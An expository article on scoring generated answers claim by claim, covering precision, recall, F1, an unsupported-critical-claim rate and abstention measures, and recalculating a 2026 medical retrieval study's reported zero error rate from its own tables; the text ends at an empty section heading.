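# Measuring unsupported critical claims and retained usable information in generated answers

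## Claims, labels and the counts behind precision, recall and F1

In claim-level evaluation, an evaluator grades a written answer, usually one from a large language model, by splitting it into single statements and checking each against evidence. The evaluator checks statements separately because a long answer is seldom entirely right or wrong, and a single mark would hide which part failed. For example, a reply about a medicine may give the correct use and dose but include an invented interaction. Many of the systems tested use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they fetch documents relevant to the question and write the answer from them, so the evaluator has a defined set of texts to check against.

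A system that generates answers can make a serious claim that its evidence does not support, or it can leave out correct content that the reader needed. Saying nothing avoids the first error completely, and repeating everything the system finds avoids much of the second, so evaluators need to measure both. Each measure is a simple fraction, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to count in the numerator and denominator.

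### From an answer to a list of claims

A claim here is one statement that somebody can check against evidence by itself. Splitting an answer into claims is called decomposition, and evaluators now mostly use a language model for this. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a four-step method called Claimify. First, a program splits the answer into sentences. A model then drops sentences that contain nothing verifiable and removes opinion from sentences that also contain verifiable content. Next, it looks for ambiguity, such as a "they" that could refer to several groups, and discards the sentence if the question and the surrounding text do not settle the meaning. Finally, it breaks the remaining sentences into claims that make sense alone, with any context it inferred in square brackets.

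These choices affect the final score. A sentence that the model discards is left out of every denominator, so an answer that is half vague advice is scored only on the other half. There is also no natural point at which to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence saying that California and New York banned plastic bags, which clearly contains two claims, but one could also extract "California exists". Splitting an error in two counts it twice, and splitting a correct sentence into trivial claims inflates the score, so scores from two different splitters are hard to compare even if neither makes a mistake.

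Some evaluations instead start from a fixed list of candidate claims for each question, and the system chooses which ones to state. One advantage is that the list also includes the claims the system left out.

### What the labels record

Evaluators then give each claim a label. Labeling schemes differ in wording, but four outcomes recur: the evidence supports the claim, supports it with conditions, contradicts it, or neither supports nor contradicts it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines most of these outcomes logically for summaries of a document D. A sentence s is supported if D implies s, contradicted if D implies the negation of s, and fabricated if D implies neither and s does not follow even when outside knowledge is added to D.

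Claims that drop a condition need their own label because the omission can make a sound statement dangerous. Suppose a leaflet allows a drug in kidney disease at half the usual dose. The claim that kidney patients may take the drug is supported only if it mentions the half dose. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) grades machine-written reports on the contents of phones and uses a separate label for a claim that goes beyond the evidence or omits a required qualifier. Automatic checkers are weak at catching such claims. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that its own checker may treat hedged evidence and a firmer restatement of it as equivalent.

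All these labels describe the relation between a claim and a chosen source, not whether the claim is true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard framework for this relation, called Attributable to Identified Sources. A true claim is labelled unsupported if the source omits the evidence for it, and a false claim is labelled supported if it repeats an error in the source.

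Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries and found that about 9%, averaged over the models, followed from the document only with outside knowledge. One summary said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had won the Masters six times, where the document mentioned a green jacket. Whether a labeller calls that claim supported depends on whether they know that Masters winners receive a green jacket. An evaluation therefore has to specify in advance which source counts and how much outside knowledge labellers may use. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) point out in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* that a model can write a claim from memory and cite a passage that happens to fit, so even full support doesn't show that the claim came from the passage.

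### Two ways to call a claim critical

An ordinary count of unsupported claims treats a wrong dose and a wrong publication year alike. One reason to separate them is that models with matched accuracy can differ tenfold in how often they make catastrophic errors, which *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) found by grading the errors of 21 models on a nine-level severity scale.

One way to identify critical claims is by subject. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, lists the subjects that carry risk in answers to patients: instructions to start, stop or change a treatment, contraindications, doses, advice on how urgently to seek care, and high-alert medicines such as insulin. Doshi also includes overconfident wording. A program can find most of these by matching phrases, which takes little computation and is repeatable. But Doshi concedes that phrase matching may miss subtle forms of unsafe advice and overestimate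 the risk of harmless text.

The alternative is to ask how much harm would follow if the claim were wrong and somebody acted on it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated harmful recommendations on a five-class World Health Organization scale from no harm to death. In *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), veterinarians and veterinary students rated claims from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm), regardless of whether the claim was correct, which keeps the seriousness of the subject separate from whether the system got it right.

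The two tests can give different results. "Swallow the tablet with water" is a treatment instruction, but it matters little. "The capsule contains no peanut oil" names no dose or treatment, yet an error there could kill an allergic reader. Harm is closer to what we want to know, but people agree on it less. In the veterinary study, raters reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.462 on harm and 0.623 on support, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

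### The formulas, with one worked example

For a single question, let E be the set of claims the system expresses and U the set of usable claims. A claim is usable if, according to the reference labels, an answer may state it outright or with conditions. E∩U is the set of usable claims the system expressed, and vertical bars denote the number of claims in a set.

- Precision = |E∩U| / |E|, the share of what the system said that was usable.
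- Recall = |E∩U| / |U|, the share of what was usable that the system said.
- F1 = 2|E∩U| / (|E| + |U|), which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Let K be the set of claims marked critical. The Unsupported Critical Claim Rate (UCCR) is the number of claims in both E and K that are not in U, divided by the number in both E and K. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Kan, 2026) introduced that name, and calls the recall of usable claims Partial Answer Utility (PAU). "Unsupported" here also covers critical claims that are contradicted.

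Suppose there are ten candidate claims about a drug, of which seven are usable. Four of the ten are critical, and one of those four is unsupported. So there are three usable critical claims, four usable minor ones, one unsupported critical claim and two unsupported minor ones.

System A's answer contains six usable claims, including all three usable critical claims, and both unsupported minor claims. System B's answer contains the same six usable claims, one unsupported minor claim and the unsupported critical claim. System C's answer contains no claims, and System D's contains all ten.

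| System | Claims expressed | Precision | Recall | F1 | UCCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 12/15 = 0.80 | 0/3 = 0 |
| B | 8 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 12/15 = 0.80 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0/0, undefined | 0/7 = 0 | 0/7 = 0 | 0/0, set to 0 |
| D | 10 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 14/17 = 0.82 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

A and B have the same F1, even though B makes an unsupported critical claim. D makes the same error and has the highest F1 of the four. UCCR alone has the opposite defect, because it gives the silent system the same score as A.

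Weighting precision more heavily than recall does not separate A from B. F-beta, the usual weighted version of F1, equals (1 + β²)|E∩U| / (|E| + β²|U|). A β below 1 favours precision and a β above 1 favours recall. Both systems score 0.77 with β = 0.5 and 0.83 with β = 2. They tie at every value of β because the formula contains only the sizes of E, U and their overlap, which are the same for both systems.

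Weighting individual claims does distinguish A from B. Kartáč and colleagues weight each claim by its harm rating w raised to a power p. Their score is 1 minus the unsupported claims' share of the passage's total weight. They set p at 2.426 so that, with one claim at each of the five harm levels, the most harmful claim has half the total weight. In a simpler version, with weights of 5 for critical claims and 1 for minor ones, the unsupported share is 2/20 = 0.10 for A and 6/24 = 0.25 for B.

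Accounting for harm raised the correlation with the experts' score much less when the score was divided by the total. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the normalised score over whole answers had a correlation of 0.760, against 0.757 when the judge ignored harm. For the plain sum, the correlations were 0.726 with harm and 0.655 without it. Dividing by the total removes the magnitude of the harm at stake, so the normalised score depends mainly on whether the claims have support. The veterinary score also covers only claims present in the text, so it does not measure omissions.

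Recall measures omissions, but it requires a complete list U, which most open questions do not have. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) avoids this problem by using Formula One, where timing data determine every fact that a good explanation of a pit stop should contain. A model that states one safe fact there scores a precision of 1.0. Among the Portuguese answers, grok-4.3 had the highest precision, 0.89, but it covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts and had the lowest F1 of the six models, 0.61. The model with the highest F1, claude-sonnet-4-6, had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.84.

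The lead in precision was only 0.001 (0.887 against 0.886 for gpt-5.5), so the example shows the spread in recall more than any special caution in one model. Santillana also tested the objection that the models had not been asked for complete answers. When five models were told to give every supportable fact, their mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

The names of these quantities vary more than their formulas, so it is safest to identify a metric by its denominator rather than its name. In *Wyvern* (2026), "citation recall" is the share of a report's claims that their cited references support. Its denominator is the number of claims in the report, so in the terms used here it is a form of precision.

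### Choices that change the score

#### Empty answers

When a system outputs nothing, precision and UCCR are both 0/0, and recent papers handle this differently. Kan defines UCCR as zero when an answer expresses no critical claim. Das and colleagues report a measure as "not applicable" when its denominator is zero. Ozturk and Aydiner would report it as "not estimable" in an evaluation protocol they have proposed but not yet run. *PANINI-DR* (2026) rebuilds each answer from only the claims that a model auditor accepts. It keeps every question in the average and penalizes an empty rebuilt answer with a score of zero.

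Each convention suits some purpose. Zero is a fair count of the harm a silent system does, but a rate of zero implies that the system faced critical claims and handled them well. Printing the number of critical claims beside the rate would remove most of the confusion.

Sometimes nobody chooses the convention and the software supplies one. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) ran 250 biomedical questions through five retrieval methods and once with no documents at all. An automatic faithfulness score, meant to measure whether the fetched text supports the answer, was between 0.893 and 0.902 with documents and 0.978 without them. Bal and Puhan explain that an answer with no context has nothing to contradict. The higher score did not mean better answers, since answer relevance fell from at least 0.658 with documents to 0.287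 without them.

It is better to check whether each abstention, meaning a withheld answer or claim, was correct. *Attribute or Abstain* (Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed, 2026) tested three systems on questions about African companies, 24 of them fictitious, and counted every blank field as a prediction that no public page answers it. Abstention then has its own precision, the share of blank fields that were in fact unanswerable, and its own recall, the share of unanswerable fields left blank. Konexium, a multi-step agent pipeline, had an abstention recall of 0.89, but its precision was only 0.52, and it had never started any research on 45 of the 66 questions about named companies.

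#### Claims that nobody can check

Some text contains nothing to check, and some claims rest on evidence that the evaluator cannot open. Das and colleagues exclude the first kind from the denominator of the error rate. One of their reports, written by a Llama model, contained 20 claims. They excluded 17 as non-substantive, and the remaining three were all unsupported. The error rate is therefore 3/3, or 100%, while counting all 20 claims would give 3/20, or 15%, which is also correct.

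Claims whose evidence is unreachable are a harder case, since excluding them could raise the score of a system whose citations do not open. Ozturk and Aydiner would include them. Their main rate divides the number of fully supported claims by the number of material claims, meaning statements that could reasonably affect how a reader interprets or acts on the answer. A second rate divides by only the material claims whose evidence a reviewer could assess, and they would always report it with the share of material claims that were assessable. Suppose an answer makes 20 material claims, and a reviewer can assess the evidence for ten and finds that it fully supports nine of them. The first rate is 0.45 and the second is 0.90.

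Gibba and colleagues made the opposite choice for cited web pages they could not open. They excluded the claims citing those pages from precision and reported the unreachable rate alongside it, reasoning that a system should neither gain nor lose from websites that block automated visitors. The decision hardly affected their results because the unreachable rates were 2% or less, but it would matter a great deal in a field where most sources are behind a paywall.

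#### Pooling and averaging

There are two ways to calculate a single score for many answers. Pooling adds up the claim counts from all the answers and calculates the score from the totals. Averaging calculates a score for each answer and takes the mean. Suppose one answer makes two claims, both supported, and another makes 18, of which two are supported. The pooled precision is 4/20 = 0.20, while the average is (1.00 + 0.11)/2 = 0.56.

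The company study shows a real difference of this size. Konexium's precision was 0.68 when averaged over questions and 0.39 when pooled over claims. On 20 questions about a named company, it reported other firms instead, sometimes more than a dozen at once, and all of those claims were wrong. Averaging counts each such answer once, while pooling counts every false claim in it. The two simpler systems made few errors and scored 0.98 by both methods. Gibba and colleagues report both figures but made the per-question one their headline so that a few long answers could not dominate. They disclose that they chose it after seeing the labels. Das and colleagues pool throughout. For their second phone, the pooled rate of unsupported or contradicted claims is 81%, while the mean of the three reports' rates would be 86%.

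Averaging per-answer rates is misleading when answers with no critical claims are scored as zero. Suppose 90 of 100 answers contain no critical claim, and the other ten contain one each, five of which are unsupported. The pooled UCCR is 5/10, or 50%, but the average across all 100 answers is 5%. The lower figure mostly reflects how rarely critical subjects came up.

### Risk and coverage

Research on selective prediction, which studies models that may decline to answer, has long measured how often a model answers separately from how often its answers are wrong. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions, which it credits to Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017). If a system answers a subset A of N questions, coverage is |A|/N, the share it answers. Risk is the number of wrong answers in A divided by |A|, the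 error rate among its answers.

Zhang and colleagues show why a single number is not enough to compare models that can abstain. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. Over all questions, the first has the lower error rate (0.05% against 8%), but the second has the higher accuracy (72% against 4.95%). Accuracy counts an abstention as a mistake, and the overall error rate counts it as a correct answer. Neither figure shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare risk at equal coverage. If a system has an adjustable confidence threshold, varying it traces a curve of risk against coverage, and the area under that curve summarizes performance across all settings.

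Coverage and risk can also be measured over claims instead of questions. For system A in the drug example, coverage is 8/10, because it expressed eight of the ten candidate claims, and risk is 2/8, which is 1 minus precision. Coverage here differs from recall because its denominator includes the claims that the system was right to withhold. Santillana, however, uses "coverage" for recall, and Gibba and colleagues use it for the share of answerable fields that a system fills with a supported value.

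### Agreement between labellers

Every formula above takes the labels as given, but labels can vary widely depending on the checker. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two automatic checkers over the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's answer service. MiniCheck, a small model, labeled 28.8% of the claims unsupported, while a general language model acting as judge labeled 11.0% unsupported. The share of supported claims is therefore 0.71 with the first checker and 0.89 with the second.

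The usual measure of agreement between two labellers is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two labellers agree, and p_e is the share expected if each assigned labels at random but in the same proportions as before. To calculate p_e, the two labellers' shares for each label are multiplied together and the products are added up. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

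In the Reddit data, both checkers called 8.7% of the claims unsupported, and at least one did so for 31.1%, so both accepted the remaining 68.9%. Observed agreement is therefore 0.087 + 0.689 = 0.776. The checkers individually called 28.8% and 11.0% of the claims unsupported, so expected agreement is 0.288 × 0.110 + 0.712 × 0.890 = 0.665. Kappa is 0.111/0.335, or about 0.33, which indicates much weaker agreement than the 78% figure suggests. The paper reports kappa separately by type of evidence, with 0.42 for comments the service quoted in its answer and 0.09 for comments it retrieved but did not show.

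Kappa's correction for chance agreement lowers the score most when one label dominates. Gibba and colleagues had two people work together to label 102 claims that a language model had already judged. The people and the model agreed on 76 claims, or 75%, yet kappa was −0.04. The people gave 95% of the claims the same label, and with proportions that uneven, chance alone would produce about 75% agreement.

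In 18 of the 26 disagreements, the system had described a company other than the one in the question. The people marked the claim as supported because the cited page did describe that other company, but the written guide's rule was to mark it as an error. Applying that rule to the human labels raises kappa to 0.78. Gibba and colleagues do not count that as validation, because it replaces the people's judgement with the rule, and they report the human check as failed. A second language model, given the same instructions, agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.94. That agreement is high, but the two models may make the same errors, which kappa between them cannot reveal.

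## A medical study that scores critical errors and retained claims separately

Kan introduced UCCR and PAU for questions about medicines where the retrieved documents support some claims and not others. In Kan's example, the documents contain enough evidence to state a dosing constraint, too little for advice on monitoring, and contradictory evidence about a contraindication (a reason not to use the drug). A system that answers everything makes two claims it cannot support. Abstaining avoids both errors but also withholds the dosing constraint, which the reader could have used.

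### Mixed evidence and the choice to answer or abstain

Documents about medicines seem to disagree often, although the exact rate is hard to determine. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, started with 1,476 medicines regulated in Australia and six standard patient questions about each, such as how to use it. They searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for relevant abstracts and scored each abstract from 0 to 1 for how strongly it contradicted the others found for the same question. About 56% of the abstracts scored 0.6 or more. This probably overstates the disagreement, because the method compares two abstracts using only the pair of sentences that a model judges most contradictory.

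Javadi and colleagues then gave five language models either the abstracts most similar to the question or the most contradictory ones, and measured how many words the answers shared with the official leaflets. They reported that contradictory abstracts reduced this overlap by an average of 18.2%, but their published scores imply about 13%. The least contradictory abstracts also reduced it by about 9%, so much of the fall may come from giving the models less relevant text.

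Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, isolated the effect of conflict better. They used 920 yes/no health questions, each with one web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. Six models had a mean accuracy of 0.916 when they saw only the correct page. With both pages, accuracy was 0.825 if the correct page came first and 0.714 if it came second. The models had to answer yes or no, and reversing the order of the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of their answers, depending on the model.

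Many systems deal with this by declining to answer. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) describes a verifier that labels a proposed answer as supported, refuted or insufficiently supported, and allows the system to answer only if the label is "supported". Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that partial, missing and contradictory evidence differ in meaning, but the system abstains in all three cases, so the reader sees no difference between them.

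The problem remains if a system splits the question into smaller parts but still gives a single verdict. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, break a scientific claim into conditions and mark some of them as critical. Their system supports the claim only if the evidence supports every critical condition, and refutes it if the evidence contradicts any one of them. It withholds the whole verdict when its confidence is below a threshold. They assume that wrongly supporting a claim carries a larger penalty than wrongly refuting one, and that abstaining carries none. A system that only minimised those penalties would never answer. Kan instead lets the system abstain from individual claims.

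### From documents to an action

Kan's system first uses templates to turn the question into candidate claims, and it identifies the question's intent, meaning the kind of information sought, such as a dose or an interaction. It then gives each claim three scores against each retrieved document:

- support, for evidence that bears the claim out
- conflict, for evidence against it
- limitation, for evidence that it holds only under some condition.

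The scoring relies on verbal cues in the text.

For each kind of score, the system keeps the highest value found in any document. Suppose one document has a support score of 0.9 and a conflict score of 0 for a claim, while a second has a support score of 0.1 and a conflict score of 0.8. The maximum scores are 0.9 for support and 0.8 for conflict, which show the disagreement clearly. The averages would be 0.5 and 0.4, which could also come from two vague documents.

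Qiu and colleagues point out that taking the maximum leads a system to answer too often when one passage looks supportive but another necessary fact is missing. For example, a claim that a kidney patient may take two drugs together might need one document about kidney disease and another about the interaction. A high support score from the first document would hide the absence of the second.

The system next uses the three scores and the question's intent to give each claim one of four statuses:

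- *Certified* claims have direct support.
- *Condition-limited* claims hold only with a qualification.
- *Conflicting* claims face material evidence against them.
- *Omitted* claims stay out of the answer.

The rules for this step are fixed and hand-written, and they contain 141 numerical constants. They differ by intent, with general thresholds for cases that no special rule covers. The system records each expressed claim with its evidence in what Kan calls a certificate.

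Finally, the system chooses one of four actions for the whole answer, checking them in a fixed order. It chooses *abstain* if it cannot express any claim, and *conflict* if the selected claims include a material conflict. It chooses *full* if it has certified every critical claim that the question requires. Otherwise, it chooses *partial*.

In Kan's example, the dose would be certified, the monitoring advice omitted and the contraindication marked as conflicting. The action would be "conflict", but the dose would still be in the certificate. If the documents did not mention the contraindication, the action would be "partial".

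### Scores and data

Kan reports five measures because each misses something. Kan calculates UCCR within the certificate, so it measures whether expressed claims meet the study's own evidence rules rather than counting clinical errors.

One version of Kan's system used retrieval without selection and had a perfect PAU because it expressed every usable claim, along with some others. Kan therefore adds F1 and claim precision, which the paper calls PAU precision. That version's PAU precision was 0.9522 on the development questions and 0.9373 on the test questions.

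The fifth measure, action accuracy, is the share of questions on which the system's chosen action matches the reference label. It is meant to detect systems that select suitable claims but present a disputed or conditional matter as settled.

The dataset has 2,223 items. Kan removed 120 synthetic ones from the main evaluation, leaving 1,470 for training, 314 for development (choosing settings) and 319 for testing. The reference labels are weak, meaning rules produced them from the source data and no expert judged each item.

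Most of the questions, 208 for development and 209 for testing, come from drug labels published by openFDA, the US Food and Drug Administration's public data service. According to openFDA's *Drug Labeling Overview*, manufacturers submit these labels in sections, such as indications and adverse reactions. This structure suits a system that builds claims from templates. The agency has not verified the content of the data.

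Another 40 development and 41 test questions use the agency's database of adverse-event reports. openFDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* explains that one report may list several drugs and several reactions without linking any drug to any reaction, so it cannot establish that a drug caused harm. A claim can therefore be supported in Kan's sense and still be weak evidence of the drug's effects. The remaining questions come from PubMed papers (37 and 38) and PubMedQA, an existing set of biomedical research questions (29 and 31).

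The reference actions are unevenly distributed. The test set has 187 full, 112 partial and 20 conflict actions, and the development set has 156, 143 and 15. Neither set has a question where abstaining is correct, so Kan tests abstention separately. Both sets contain as many critical claims as questions, which makes them much simpler than the three-claim example that motivates the design.

### Results and comparisons

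The table gives the development result first, then the test result. Every system listed except the last has a UCCR of zero.

| System | UCCR | PAU | F1 | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full selector | 0.0000 / 0.0000 | 1.0000 / 0.9967 | 0.9950 / 0.9851 | 0.9204 / 0.8997 |
| Same selector, learned relation scores | 0.0000 / 0.0000 | 0.9766 / 0.9900 | 0.9815 / 0.9801 | 0.8758 / 0.8652 |
| Claim selection with an inference model | 0.0000 / 0.0000 | 0.8595 / 0.8094 | 0.9179 / 0.8768 | 0.7484 / 0.6614 |
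| Tuned thresholds | 0.0000 / 0.0000 | 0.9933 / 0.9732 | 0.9754 / 0.9620 | 0.5223 / 0.5517 |
| Answer or abstain, guided by type of question | 0.0000 / 0.0000 | 0.9732 / 0.9599 | 0.9652 / 0.9551 | 0.4777 / 0.5611 |
| Binary answer or abstain | 0.0000 / 0.0000 | 0.7793 / 0.7659 | 0.8535 / 0.8373 | 0.4076 / 0.4671 |
| Direct answer | 0.2070 / 0.2194 | 0.7860 / 0.7692 | 0.9755 / 0.9676 | 0.4968 / 0.5862 |

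The full selector missed one of the 299 usable claims in the test set, giving it a PAU of 0.9967. Its PAU precision was 0.9901 on development questions and 0.9739 on test questions, so it also expressed a few claims outside the usable set, but these did not raise UCCR.

The results for binary answer-or-abstain support Kan's argument most clearly. This method also had a UCCR of zero, but it withheld 66 of the 299 usable claims in the development set and 70 of the 299 in the test set.

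The binary baseline's low action accuracy is weaker evidence, because the test makes a low score unavoidable. Kan counts "answer" as full and "abstain" as abstain, and abstaining is never correct on these questions. A binary system can therefore be right only when the reference action is full, which limits its accuracy to 156/314 (0.4968) on development questions and 187/319 (0.5862) on test questions. The direct answer always counts as full, so it scores exactly at these limits. The table's second answer-or-abstain system, which adjusts its behaviour to the type of question, comes close to the limit and keeps most of the usable claims. Withholding answers therefore does not have to lose a fifth of the content, and the binary baseline may be a poor example of an answer-or-abstain system.

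If the direct answer's recall is 0.786, its F1 cannot exceed 0.88 even with perfect precision, yet the reported F1 is 0.9755. A system that expressed all 314 claims, 299 of them usable, would have that F1, so the PAU and F1 in that row appear to count different things. The F1 shows only how well a system can score by saying everything, and it is higher than the F1 of the binary system that made no critical errors.

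The system with tuned thresholds is a fairer comparison because it can use all four actions. Kan searched for threshold settings with a UCCR of zero on the development questions and chose among them by PAU, then action accuracy, then F1. The tuned system retains nearly as many usable claims as the full selector but chooses the right action for only about half of the questions. On the test set, the full selector's action accuracy was higher by 0.3480 (95% interval 0.2915 to 0.4075), while its PAU was higher by only 0.0234 (95% interval 0.0068 to 0.0435). Kan estimated these intervals by resampling the questions 1,000 times.

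The thresholds are also sensitive to small changes. Raising the threshold for condition-limited claims by 0.05 cut PAU on the development questions from 0.9933 to 0.8161. The same change had no effect on the full selector, whose decisions depend mostly on its rules for each intent. Those rules are somewhat sensitive too. Lowering the support scores by 0.10 for questions about what a drug treats reduced overall action accuracy by about 0.04 on both sets, the largest drop Kan found.

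Kan also tested whether the scoring of claims against documents explains the results. Keeping the selector but replacing the cue-based scores with learned ones lowered action accuracy by 0.0446 on development questions and 0.0345 on test questions. A standard natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text implies or contradicts another, did considerably worse. Removing the intent rules lowered accuracy far more than switching to learned scores, so Kan attributes the main improvement to the policy that selects claims and actions. However, intent alone predicts much of the action label, so the improvement does not come purely from reading evidence better.

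### New sources and missing evidence

No test question appears in the training set, but 241 of the 319 share a source web address with a training item and 169 share the evidence text. Kan therefore scored the questions whose address and text were both new, 82 in the development set and 78 in the test set.

On these questions, the full selector still had a UCCR of zero and a PAU of 1.0000, but its action accuracy was 0.7805 on development questions and 0.7692 on test questions. Action accuracy was lower for tuned thresholds (0.5854 and 0.5256) and for the selector with learned scores (0.6341 and 0.5769).

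The fall from about 0.90 comes from a change in the mix of questions, not directly from unfamiliar evidence. The stricter slice contains no questions from the openFDA drug labels, because all of them share an address with the training data. PubMedQA questions, the hardest for the system, therefore rise from about 10% of the test set to 40% of the slice. The system's accuracy on the PubMed and PubMedQA questions is the same as in the main results because they are the same questions. The slice doesn't test how the system would perform on new drug labels, although drug labels make up the largest part of the data.

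PubMedQA accounts for 14 of the 18 errors on the development slice and 15 of the 18 on the test slice. The system's action accuracy on PubMedQA was 0.5172 in the development slice and 0.5161 in the test slice, compared with 0.9245 and 0.9362 on the rest of each slice.

The difficulty probably lies in what the original labels mean. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes its questions from the titles of papers and removes the conclusion from each abstract, leaving the rest as the text from which to answer yes, no or maybe. One question is whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm. According to the abstract, 16% of patients on statins developed it, compared with 33% of the others, and the label is yes. Of the 1,000 labelled questions, 55.2% are labelled yes, 33.8% no and 11.0% maybe.

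Kan notes that these answers do not correspond exactly to full, conflict and partial. A trial that clearly finds no benefit justifies the answer "no", but its evidence isn't in conflict. A "yes" may hold only for the kind of patient studied, which would make a partial answer more suitable. Kan finds that most of the system's errors on PubMedQA come from confusing full and partial.

The original task is not easy either. Abdaljalil and colleagues tested six language models on PubMedQA and found accuracies between 35% and 56%, while always answering yes would be correct for 55.2% of the labelled set. These accuracies are for yes/no/maybe answers, so they are not directly comparable with Kan's action accuracy, but they suggest that short research abstracts are hard for systems that check separate statements against evidence.

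For the much simpler abstention test, Kan deleted all the evidence from the same development and test questions, so abstaining was always correct. The full selector and the tuned thresholds both abstained on all 314 development questions and all 319 test questions. The version with retrieval but no selection still expressed its claims and had a UCCR of 1.0000.

Kan presents this only as a check that the fourth action works. Recognising an empty set of documents is far easier than recognising that a relevant document lacks the necessary fact. Qiu and colleagues' benchmark includes that harder case, with passages on the right topic that omit a step needed for the answer. Kan says that testing natural abstention would require new data, and that evidence for clinical use would also need independent sources and expert judgement.

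### The case for judging claims apart from answers

Kan argues that evaluators should score the selection of claims separately from the choice of answer. From a single answer-or-abstain decision, an auditor can't tell whether a system had no evidence or had good evidence for the dose but not for monitoring. The certificate lets the auditor distinguish these cases by showing which claims the system expressed and which document it relied on for each.

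Action accuracy cannot replace that record. A rule that guesses the action from the type of question may often be right, but it selects no claims and provides no evidence to inspect. Good claim selection does not guarantee the right action either. On the PubMedQA test questions, the full selector retained every usable claim (a PAU of 1.0000) but chose the right action for only 16 of 31.

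## Recounting that study: its zero error rate and its labels

Kan's main safety result is that the full selector had a UCCR of zero on both the development and the test questions, but the paper's formula does not give zero. The formula counts expressed critical claims outside the usable set, and the paper's other scores imply that the full selector expressed three such claims on the development questions and eight on the test questions. Kan reports neither count. Both are calculated from the published tables, as are the other counts below unless attributed to Kan.

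### Recovering the counts

Kan reports that the full selector expressed 302 critical claims on the development questions and 306 on the test questions. An appendix on risk and coverage lists the selector's coverage, the share of all critical claims that it selected, as 0.9618 and 0.9592. The development set therefore has 302/0.9618 ≈ 314 critical claims, and the test set has 306/0.9592 ≈ 319. The sets also contain 314 and 319 questions, so each question almost certainly has one critical claim.

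The main test therefore includes no case like Kan's three-claim example. With only one claim, "partial" can only mean that the claim needs a condition, not that the system stated one claim and left out another.

The number of usable claims follows from the results of the version that used retrieval without selection, which expressed every claim. Its PAU precision was 0.9522 on the development set and 0.9373 on the test set, which gives 0.9522 × 314 ≈ 299 and 0.9373 × 319 ≈ 299 usable claims. The reference action is full or partial for exactly 299 questions in each set, so the remaining 15 development claims and 20 test claims appear to be those from the "conflict" questions.

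The full selector had a PAU of 1.0000 on the development questions, so it expressed all 299 usable claims. Its PAU precision of 0.9901 means that it expressed 299/0.9901 = 302 claims in total, three of them not usable. On the test questions, it expressed 0.9967 × 299 = 298 usable claims out of 298/0.9739 = 306 in total, so eight were not usable. Both totals match Kan's counts of expressed *critical* claims, so the claims that were not usable must be critical too.

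Kan's formula therefore gives a UCCR of 3/302 = 0.0099 for development and 8/306 = 0.0261 for the test. Kan reports both figures in the paper's appendix on risk and coverage, but calls them "risk" and defines that term in almost the same words as UCCR.

The same method works for the other systems, because PAU and F1 determine the number of expressed claims. For example, the binary answer-or-abstain system had a PAU of 0.7793 on the development questions, or 233 usable claims out of 299. Its F1 of 0.8535 equals 2 × 233 divided by the sum of the expressed claims and those 299. The sum is therefore 546, so the system expressed 247 claims, of which 14 were not usable.

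| System | Reported UCCR | Recalculated, development | Recalculated, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full selector | 0 / 0 | 3/302 = 0.010 | 8/306 = 0.026 |
| Same selector, learned relation scores | 0 / 0 | 4/296 = 0.014 | 9/305 = 0.030 |
| Claim selection with an inference model | 0 / 0 | 4/261 = 0.015 | 11/253 = 0.043 |
| Tuned thresholds | 0 / 0 | 13/310 = 0.042 | 15/306 = 0.049 |
| Answer or abstain, guided by type of question | 0 / 0 | 13/304 = 0.043 | 15/302 = 0.050 |
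| Binary answer or abstain | 0 / 0 | 14/247 = 0.057 | 19/248 = 0.077 |
| Retrieval without selection | 0.0860 / 0.0878 | 15/314 = 0.048 | 20/319 = 0.063 |

Kan's system looks better in some ways in the recount than in the published table. Six systems tie at an error rate of zero in the table, but under the printed formula the full selector has the lowest rate on both sets, although it leads the version with learned scores by only one claim. The binary system does worse than Kan reports. Its rate is higher than that of the version that stated everything, because it withheld many usable claims and almost no unusable ones.

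All these rates are low partly because only 35 of the 633 claims in the two sets were not usable. The full selector expressed 11 of those 35, or 31%, compared with 28 for tuned thresholds and 33 for the binary system. For judging how well a system holds back disputed claims, 31% is more informative than 1% or 3%.

### What the reported rate might be counting

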